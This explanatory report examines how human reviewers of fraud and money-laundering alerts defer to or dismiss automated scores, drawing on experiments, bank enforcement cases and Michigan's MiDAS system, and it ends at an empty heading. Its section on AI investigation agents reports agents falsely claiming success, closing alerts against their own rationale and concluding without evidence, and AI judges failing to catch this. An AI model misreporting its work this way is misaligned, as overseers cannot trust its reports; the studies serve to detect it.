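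Suppose an analyst puts the chance of fraud at 20%, sees a score equivalent to 80% and settles on 50%. The analyst has moved halfway to the score, so the weight given to the score is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the analyst ignored the score and 1 if the analyst adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested anchoring with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round they judged half the images under time pressure. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. In about 7% of the 560 assessments, an expert replaced a correct first judgment with a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals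 more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give advice a weight of about one half if it is well intentioned and independent. The experts' performance also improved overall. Everyone had the AI's help in the second round, so some of the reversals may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice. The 7% is therefore probably an upper estimate for this task.

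For fraud control, the main problem is that an organisation may count a reviewer's agreement with the score as independent confirmation. If seeing the score has already shifted the reviewer's judgment towards it, a high score and a confirmed flag are partly the same evidence. When reviewers see the score from the start, the organisation can't detect this influence in its ordinary records, because they contain no earlier judgment to compare with the final one.

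### Missing what is rare

Research on visual search may explain the opposite failure, in which reviewers dismiss real fraud. Radiologists were the first to worry that they might miss abnormalities because they saw so few. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Wolfe and colleagues were the first in visual cognition to study this, and they found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of images contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

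The effect also appears in real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in ordinary practice than in that session. The cancers were the same in both settings, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

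When targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer targets, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. They also seem to decide faster that nothing is there, after looking at fewer objects.

Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. The merchant's cost estimates, three times the order's value for a missed fraud and 0.8 times for a wrongful rejection, show why. An analyst should reject an order when

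odds of fraud before review × strength of the evidence > 0.8 / 3

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is in a fraudulent order than in an honest one. If 15% of the orders in the queue are fraudulent, evidence that is 1.5 times likelier under fraud is enough. If only 2% are, it has to be 13 times likelier. A careful analyst would therefore clear more borderline cases in the second queue and miss more fraud as a result. Looking at less of the file is harder to justify when a missed fraud is expensive, because the analyst gives up evidence that might have settled the case.

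The rare-target effect could cause a bank's investigators to miss a considerable share of real fraud. If 20 of 1,000 alerts are real and investigators miss 40% of them, eight frauds get through. Applying the 40% figure to fraud analysts is speculative, though, because they read records and follow up details, which is quite different from searching an image. Which item is rare also depends on the queue. If 95% of flags were correct, the false ones would be rare, and the same effect would lead reviewers to confirm them.

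### The effort of a correction

People can be expected to choose an answer more often if it takes less work than the alternative. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Workers had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

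The workers who had to supply a replacement made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, cites this result as evidence about automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%). When the analysis adjusted for the workers' characteristics, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The extra effort made people more reluctant to object, whether or not an objection was justified, but didn't make them less accurate overall.

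The experiment also tested whether first impressions matter by showing some workers three correct figures first and others three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers also made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75 on top of £1.95, so a larger or more attainable reward might have worked.

The workers' attitudes towards AI, which the researchers measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than the demographic factors did. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. But fewer than half the workers completed the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical workers may have differed in other ways.

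Some of the workers' apparent deference was probably ignorance of the task's definitions. They caught 82% of the figures with typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a definition. On average they spent 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. A worker who doesn't understand a definition can look carefully and still accept a wrong figure. Similarly, a fraud reviewer who doesn't recognise a new kind of scam may examine it carefully and still clear it.

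This trial shows that a small difference in effort changes the answers people give. In a fraud queue, this could lead to either failure. Reviewers who must write a justification for overturning a flag have a reason to confirm it, and those who must open a full investigation to uphold an alert have a reason to close it. The trial was not a good test of excessive trust in a reliable system, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

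### Fear of blame

A reviewer may also choose the decision that is easier to defend afterwards. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. Letting the system's flag stand can feel like inaction, while overriding it makes the decision the reviewer's own. If the override is wrong, there is a record of the reviewer overruling a correct decision. If this explanation is right, reviewers should override less often when managers can trace overrides to them but rarely trace wrongful confirmations.

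This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. In the closest experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change how well those pilots did. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

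Being accountable for overall performance gives a pilot a reason to check everything, but a reviewer who expects criticism only for overrides has a reason to avoid them. The experiment with pilots didn't put participants in the reviewer's situation. The Panoptykon Foundation suggested that Polish job-centre clerks feared trouble with their superiors, which is consistent with this explanation, but it didn't measure that fear.

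### The European Commission's study of professionals

The largest experiment on professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tests whether human oversight prevents unfair treatment when an AI system recommends whom to hire or lend to. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

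They began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. To simulate work, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount to the lender. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI system: a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.

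In the summer of 2023 the professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's recommendations and 477 to see the generic AI's. They told the last group that this AI used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

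The recommendations had little influence. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the study, compare the professionals' results with what they would have earned by always following the advice:

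| Average result per applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, professionals' choice | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loan repayment, AI's choice | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed, professionals' choice | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed, AI's choice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than random selection of applicants, and access to an AI did not help them. The table may exaggerate the AI's advantage, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the finished systems on.

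The Commission's accounts of the study seem to conflict. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, regardless of its bias. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary for the public, says that they "largely ignored AI advice". A later summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says only that they were equally likely to follow either kind of AI.

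The accounts are compatible because each choice had only two options. Someone who never looked at the advice and chose by tossing a coin would agree with it 50% of the time. Suppose people follow the advice in a share w of their choices and otherwise agree with it half the time by chance:

agreement = w + (1 − w) / 2

Agreement of 55% then gives w = 10%, so on this rough calculation the advice determined about one choice in ten. "Followed in 55% of cases" is correct but makes the influence sound much greater than it was, and "largely ignored" is a fair description of the same result. The real share could be somewhat different, since people and the AI may favour the same applicants for the same reasons, such as a good interview. But the advice did have some effect of its own, because a better grade still raised an applicant's chances after the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

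Even this weak influence affected who was chosen, because the generic AI's bias was consistently in the same direction. Without an AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and the disadvantage of Italian applicants grew. In the full report, the reversal on gender appears mainly among male professionals. The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with an AI as without one.

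Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals they studied showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals did not rubber-stamp the advice, but their oversight did not prevent unfair treatment. They gave good and bad advice about the same small weight, even after they were warned about the bad advice.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. This fits the idea that people avoid decisions they might have to defend, though interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common the attitude is.

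The experiment differs from fraud review in important ways. Bankers and recruiters aren't skilled at predicting how many sums a stranger can do, and they never learned how their chosen applicants had performed, so they couldn't discover that the AI was better than they were. Their screens also didn't present either applicant as a suspect. A fraud flag accuses someone and sets a default decision, which may make it harder to disregard.

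### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when someone switched to the AI's wrong answer. They used only the easier rounds, in which a person could check the advice by eye.

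The cadets did this in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). In many of these trials, automation bias was impossible because the advice was right. In the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice. The higher figures better reflect how often wrong advice misled people, but the cadets' rate was less than half the public's on either measure.

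Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't isolate it, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, and the adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. In addition, the researchers surveyed the cadets in 2025 but the public in 2022, before AI chatbots were widely used.

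Rejecting correct advice was much more common than accepting wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, even though cadets were less likely to accept wrong advice. Some of these people may have distrusted the AI, while others were probably just confident in their first answer.

### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Some studies of real decisions find little sign of automation bias. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on judges who receive a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. They found that these estimates have affected judges' decisions modestly at most, and they found no evidence that judges generally rely on them too much.

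The strongest evidence in their review is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, an American risk score, in 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they released people who went on to reoffend, and were strict with people who would not have, at rates not significantly different from those of judges without the score. Like the Commission's 55%, the 70% does not measure influence, because judges would often have made the recommended decision anyway. In Virginia, where courts use a risk score in sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that its influence declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges gradually stopped checking.

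Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that only some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. The better judges seemed to make good use of details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

Walter cites a study of child-welfare screeners by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova in favour of human oversight. This study goes further because it includes scores known to be wrong. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a computed risk score to help decide whether to open an investigation. A technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. The researchers compared these with the scores the system should have shown, and found that screeners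 were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This was true even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

The screeners changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. They followed it selectively, as a good reviewer should, although they didn't catch every error. The result also weakens any claim that the effort or risk of overriding a system always deters reviewers, since people will sometimes override it when they have a good enough reason to disagree.

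### What a fraud queue may lack

The most plausible difference is whether reviewers have information that the software did not use. A screener hears the caller's account, and a judge may hear from the defendant and the lawyers, but a fraud reviewer often sees little beyond the data that produced the flag. If the software has already used the address, device and payment history, rechecking them gives the reviewer few grounds to disagree. The results for the better judges support this explanation, as does the merchant's better record on escalated orders, for which a senior analyst gathers more evidence. However, none of these studies gave extra information to only some reviewers, so the explanation is still an inference.

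Time pressure may also matter. In an experiment, the pathologists relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. Fraud analysts with a few minutes per alert may do the same, and judges may resist risk scores because they have more time for each case, but both are inferences from a different profession.

Reviewers' professional standing could also affect how readily they agree with the system. Judges expect to make their own decisions, and the law treats the score as advice. A junior reviewer whose employer bought the software to find fraud may see a flag as the organisation's provisional view and an override as a challenge to it. The Commission's interviews suggest this, but no experiment described here varied a reviewer's status while keeping the cases the same.

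The mix of cases also differs. In the randomised trial, almost 30% of defendants had the main outcomes that the judges were trying to predict, so judges regularly saw both kinds of case. A bank investigator may close dozens of false alerts before seeing a real one. The research on rare targets suggests that this encourages people to clear alerts without scrutiny, even if they would question a wrong risk score in court. A bank could test whether this happens with fraud alerts, which contain far more text than an X-ray, by placing known frauds in the queue.

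## Bank staff who close alerts without investigating

American regulators' penalties against banks give more direct evidence of reviewers missing real cases than the experiments do. The alerts concern money laundering, or disguising where criminal money came from. If a reviewer closes an alert without investigating, the authorities don't learn about a customer they might have wanted to investigate.

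### From alert to suspicious activity report

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to monitor their customers' transactions. They typically use software that applies rules, each designed to find a particular suspicious pattern. A well-known example is structuring, in which a customer splits up cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file on those above $10,000. When transactions match a rule, the software raises an alert. Employees can also refer a customer for investigation.

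A first-level analyst then compares the alert with what the bank knows about the customer, such as their occupation, usual transactions and earlier alerts. The analyst either closes the alert and records a reason, or escalates it to an investigator, who looks at more of the account's history and may ask the branch for an explanation. After the investigation, the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

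The standard for filing a report is fairly low. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), a settlement with the broker Merrill Lynch, describes the rule for brokers. A firm must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal money or have no apparent lawful purpose. It doesn't have to prove a crime. Banks generally have 30 days to file, and the reports are confidential, according to *The Butterfly Trust* (Lazarus, 2026), a Fortune magazine investigation.

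When an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the bank usually never finds out. Missed card fraud comes back to the merchant as a dispute, but missed money laundering rarely leads to a complaint, because the launderer benefits and the victims of the original crime rarely know which bank the money passed through. Bank analysts therefore get even less feedback on missed cases than the merchant's fraud analysts do.

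### Why most alerts lead to no report

Money laundering is rare, and the rules used to detect it also flag a lot of ordinary behaviour. A restaurant that banks its cash every few days can look as if it is structuring deposits. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a rule-based system on synthetic data. It found 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of its alerts were correct, which means between four and five false alerts for each correct one. Nasdaq Verafin estimates that false positives take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' hours, though the figure deserves some caution because the company sells software meant to reduce that burden.

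Not every bank has this problem. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their accounts. Of the alerts from the rules it replaced, 61% were useful. That share depends on how narrowly a bank writes its rules, and narrower rules may miss more cases.

When most alerts are false, a high closure rate doesn't prove that analysts are careless. In money laundering cases, banks often count an alert as a false positive when it doesn't lead to a report, so the false-positive rate depends partly on the reviewers. Suppose two banks receive the same 1,000 alerts, of which 180 are truly suspicious. If careful analysts at the first bank report 150 of the suspicious alerts, it records 85% false positives. If hurried analysts at the second report only 20, it records 98%. The second bank would appear to have worse software,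 and its managers might respond by setting it to raise fewer alerts.

### Three analysts and 300 alerts a day

Analysts at CommunityBank of Texas closed alerts without enough time to investigate them. According to FinCEN's 2021 order against the bank, three analysts each handled about 100 alerts a day. That leaves about 4.8 minutes per alert in an eight-hour day with no breaks. The analysts closed alerts by selecting a stock reason.

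An average of 4.8 minutes doesn't rule out careful work on some alerts, since many are easy to explain. But an analyst who finds something suspicious and spends an hour on it uses the time meant for more than eleven other alerts. An analyst who spent an hour on each of three alerts would have about three minutes for each of the remaining 97. Analysts who escalate doubtful alerts properly therefore fall behind, which they can avoid by closing the alerts instead.

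Stock reasons make it hard to detect when analysts close alerts without investigating. An analyst can select one in a moment, and the file entry is the same whether they studied a year of transactions or none. A manager who later checks the file can see that the analyst gave a reason, but not whether it is true.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined CommunityBank $1 million in a coordinated action. The OCC (2021) found that, because of weak internal controls, the bank had failed to file complete and timely reports on about $100 million of suspicious activity. This finding concerns the controls as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much of the $100 million passed through alerts that an analyst closed too quickly.

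### Caps on the number of alerts

A bank with too few analysts can also reduce the number of alerts they receive. U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, did this for at least five years. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank ran 22 monitoring rules and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most, so the system raised a set number each month regardless of how much suspicious activity there was.

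The bank set the caps to match its staffing. In internal notes, an employee wrote that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering programme warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47% increase in alerts. As late as 2012 the bank had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. OCC supervisors warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

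U.S. Bank had good evidence of what it was missing. From 2007, it had investigators review samples of transactions just below the cut-off for raising an alert. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a SAR. That figure applies only to transactions just below the cut-off, so it doesn't mean that half of all the suppressed alerts deserved a SAR. But transactions just below a sensible cut-off would rarely lead to one, so the bank had a strong reason to lower its cut-off, and some employees wanted to do so. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

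After an account triggered an alert, U.S. Bank also blocked further alerts on it from the same system for 90 days, even if the first had led to a SAR. A limited review of three monitoring rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. Another review, of wire transfers in June 2013, found that more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts (possibly with some duplicates) and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity.

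The bank later reviewed part of the period, mostly six-month stretches in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million of activity that the suppressed alerts would have covered. FinCEN also penalised an executive, LaFontaine, whom subordinates and regulators had warned about the caps. In announcing that penalty, FinCEN said the bank had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts.

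U.S. Bank's caps had the same effect as an analyst closing alerts unread, without requiring any analyst to do so. Checking the records of individual decisions would have turned up nothing wrong, because the suppressed cases never reached anyone. The investigators' override rate or average review time would have covered only the cases the bank let them see.

### Merrill Lynch's score threshold

Merrill Lynch relied on software from its parent company, Bank of America, that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Only groups that scored at least 20 went to an investigator. New alerts could raise a group's score, but alerts in a group that stayed below 20 expired after 13 months without an investigation.

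Merrill and its parent regularly sampled groups below the threshold of 20 to estimate how many would lead to a suspicious activity report. According to the SEC, the estimated share was high for some types of group, and in some instances higher than for groups above the threshold. The companies had such results from at least April 2020 but didn't lower the threshold until December 2023. The uninvestigated groups included hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions. Merrill agreed in June 2026 to pay $7.5 million, without admitting the findings.

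If some low-scoring groups are more likely to deserve a report than some high-scoring ones, the score ranks cases in the wrong order. In that case, Merrill could have found more suspicious activity without hiring anyone. For example, if 1,000 investigations above the threshold produce 50 reports and 1,000 below it would produce 150, investigating the second set instead of the first would triple the number of reports for the same work. U.S. Bank's main problem was looking at too few cases, while Merrill also seems to have looked at some of the wrong ones.

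U.S. Bank's caps reflected a shortage of investigators, but the SEC doesn't say that Merrill's threshold did. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America found that the bank had failed to set appropriate thresholds and had too few resources for investigations, but it did not find that one caused the other. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. Either a staff shortage or inertia would explain why a company might leave a threshold unchanged for more than three years after its own samples gave it reason to change it.

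### When a client's past clears new alerts

Deutsche Bank's reviewers had a different reason to clear alerts about Jeffrey Epstein. The bank accepted Epstein as a client in 2013, five years after he pleaded guilty to soliciting a minor for prostitution, and classified him as high-risk. In early 2015 a committee decided to keep him as a client on the condition that staff scrutinise large or unusual transactions. Denis O'Connor, a compliance specialist writing for KYC360, explains that a compliance officer took "unusual" to mean unusual compared with Epstein's own past dealings, and passed this interpretation on to the team that monitored transactions.

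In March 2017 a member of that team reviewed alerts about payments to a Russian model and a publicity agent. Lazarus reports, citing the New York regulator's order, that the reviewer closed the alerts because such activity was "normal for this client". It probably was normal for Epstein, but under the officer's reading, his repeated suspicious payments made each new one less suspicious.

Investigators normally compare a transaction with the customer's history, and this is usually sensible. The restaurant's regular cash deposits are reassuring because the bank knows what a restaurant does and can check that the amounts fit. A history is much weaker evidence if nobody has established that the earlier transactions were legitimate. If staff close each alert because earlier ones were closed, a hundred closures may provide no more evidence than the first.

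The bank made a similar mistake with an old approval. When it took Epstein on, a manager wrote in an email that the bank could go ahead "so long as nothing further is identified". In October 2013 a background check on the beneficiaries of one of Epstein's trusts found that one was an alleged co-conspirator. Staff cleared the resulting alert because of that email, even though the new finding meant that the manager's condition was no longer met.

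Some employees did ask questions. In 2018 a compliance officer asked about payments to women at a Russian bank. Epstein's accountant said they were for tuition, the officer asked further, and Deutsche Bank eventually cleared the transaction. Katersky, Hill and colleagues (2020) report in *Deutsche Bank maintained accounts for Jeffrey Epstein despite 'red flags'* that the regulator concluded staff questioned very few of the problematic transactions, and that the ones they did question were "usually cleared without satisfactory explanation". Deutsche Bank paid a $150 million penalty, which also covered failings in its dealings with two other banks. It has acknowledged that accepting Epstein as a client was an error and that its processes had weaknesses.

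None of these accounts cites a staff shortage as the cause. More time per alert would have helped the analysts in Texas, but it would have done little for a reviewer told to compare Epstein's activity with his own past activity. The explanations also came largely from the client's side, through employees whose business depended on keeping him.

### How careless closures could affect the next model

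Regulators have documented much of the link between staffing and missed reports, though not all of it at one bank. U.S. Bank's internal notes link the number of investigators to the caps, and its own tests link the caps to missed reports. The CommunityBank order describes both the workload and the stock reasons. It is reasonable to infer that the analysts used stock reasons because they had so little time.

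Closing alerts without investigating them may also affect the software. Banks can train a model on past alerts to predict which new ones will lead to a report, and the obvious label for each past alert is the analysts' decision. If they closed a real case, the model learns from it as an example of innocent behaviour. This risk follows from how such models learn, but none of the enforcement findings above shows that it happened.

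How much harm it does depends on which cases the analysts miss. If they rarely report innocent customers, then for any pattern of transactions

share labelled suspicious = share truly suspicious × chance that analysts report a suspicious case

Suppose hurried analysts easily recognise structuring but can't untangle transfers between several companies in five minutes:

| Pattern | Truly suspicious | Suspicious cases reported | Labelled suspicious |
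|---|---|---|---|
| Structured cash deposits | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Transfers between several companies | 20% | 20% | 4% |

A model trained on these labels would rank company transfers below cash deposits, although the transfers are twice as likely to be suspicious. If the analysts had missed half the suspicious cases of each kind, 5% of the deposits and 10% of the transfers would be labelled suspicious. The model would underestimate both risks but still rank them correctly. Careless closures therefore do the most damage when they are concentrated in certain kinds of case, as we would expect them to be if the cause is lack of time.

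If the bank then raises alerts only on patterns with a predicted risk above 5%, nobody will see the company transfers, and the bank will collect no new labels that could correct the model. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same analysts labeled the test cases. The bank would have to investigate a sample of the cases below that threshold, as U.S. Bank did below its caps until 2012.

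### AI agents that write the investigation

Researchers and vendors are now building AI agents to do the work that the Texas analysts had little time for. These agents are language models that can look up records, decide what to look up next and write a conclusion. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which separate agents identify the type of crime, gather outside information and draft the narrative for a SAR, and another agent checks the draft. In other systems, the agent also recommends whether to close or escalate the alert, and the human reviewer receives a finished case.

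A score of 80 comes with no reasons, so an analyst who wants to justify a decision has to open the file and look for some. A finished case narrative already contains reasons that the analyst can approve and save. This can help, because the analyst can check those reasons against the records, which isn't possible with a bare number, but it also makes agreeing the easiest way to finish the case.

An attentive reader of the narrative may notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts given, but other mistakes can't be caught by reading alone. To catch an invented fact, the reader has to open the underlying record. A missing fact is even harder to catch, because every sentence can be true while the narrative leaves out the one transfer that matters. Finding that omission requires an independent search, which would use up much of the time the agent saved. A fluent paragraph can also make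 a closure that nobody checked look thoroughly investigated, whereas a stock reason is recognizable as one.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether an agent could improve on a fraud model's score. The agent received 60 synthetic payment cases that an ordinary fraud model had found difficult. It could look up the transaction, the model's score and main reasons, the connections between accounts, and similar past cases. The agent was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the score alone. It disagreed with the score eight times and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent rationale that would not have warned a reviewer of the error. Eight disagreements are too few to show that agents generally reduce accuracy, as a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

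A larger test concerned sanctions screening, in which a bank checks customers' names against lists of people it may not deal with. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three AI models on alerts from 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the British and EU lists. The models closed or escalated each alert under a written policy. They sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to the next level of review, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on dates of birth. They also wrongly cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert.

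In the planned comparison, the models' miss rates were acceptably close to the rule's. Huyut then found that 21 of the listed customers had the wrong kind of birth date because of a programming error. Without these customers, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, so the models no longer passed. A bank may not accept even a small increase in misses, because each one can breach sanctions law.

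One model treated small discrepancies in dates as proof of a different person, another treated typing errors and changes in word order as different names, and a third closed alerts despite producing a rationale for escalating them. A reviewer could catch the third model's mistake by reading the whole rationale, but not by looking only at the recommendation. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only after a fixed date check and should escalate every doubt about a name. The basic name search that ran before the models left an even larger gap, raising no alert for 6.9% of the listed people.

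Agents can also reach a conclusion without the evidence they need. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures this in simulated credit checks in which some data sources fail to respond. When the missing sources made escalation the only correct answer, a basic system decided anyway in 55.1% of cases. A version with a checking layer did so in 6.5%. But the simulation assumed that the layer would detect 85% of errors and correct 92% of those it detected, so a bank can't use the improvement to judge how well a real checker would work.

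A similar failure occurs in computer security, where analysts also face long queues of mostly false alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied AI agents on 1,247 security alerts and found that agents which had retrieved no records often dismissed real attacks. A redesigned system always retrieved something before deciding on a real attack, though it still missed seven attacks. For a bank, the number of records an agent retrieved may be a better warning sign than how convincing its narrative is.

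Another AI model used as the checker, as Naik and colleagues propose, may miss false reports of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise when an agent had wrongly reported success on general tasks, such as customer service. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the main set of tasks, while a simple classifier of the agent's wording scored 0.83. The judges seemed to rely on confident closing language instead of checking what the agent had done. Human reviewers might do better, but they read the same language and may have only a few minutes.

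*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a rare live trial of a money-mule alert system. For a month, three full-time analysts received a written explanation with each alert. The number of alerts rose from 211 a month to 302, and the share that proved useful rose from 61% to 89%, so the analysts received roughly 269 useful alerts instead of 129. They said the explanations reduced their effort. Each analyst had about 100 alerts a month, which is how many each analyst in Texas had per day.

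These results are encouraging, but they don't include how many mules the system missed. If the yield depends on the analysts' own decisions, it may partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were, since analysts are more likely to find an account suspicious after reading a good argument that it is. Testing this would require some analysts to judge the same alerts without the explanations.

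## Benefit staff who confirmed false findings of fraud

The bank analysts closed alerts that deserved an investigation, while Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made the opposite error. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency found fraud in tens of thousands of cases, and it later withdrew most of these findings. Software made some of the findings alone, and staff took part in others. Comparing the two groups provides less evidence about the staff than it first seems to.

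### How the software found fraud

The agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to respond if they used the online service and 14 if they used the post.

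If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The agency had written these rules as "logic trees", none of which could assess a claimant's intent.

MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the system began seizing their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an old address or to an online account they had stopped using. Bridge Magazine interviewed a car worker, Jason Doss, who learned of the accusation when money went missing from his pay. The agency said he owed $84,000.

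About a year before MiDAS started, the agency laid off 400 full- and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Magazine. Charette describes cutting more than 400 jobs as one of the project's aims in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, while Bridge Michigan reports a cut of more than 500. Fraud cases then rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015. The layoffs explain why the agency wanted software to decide cases, but they don't show that a larger staff would have decided them correctly.

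### What the later reviews found

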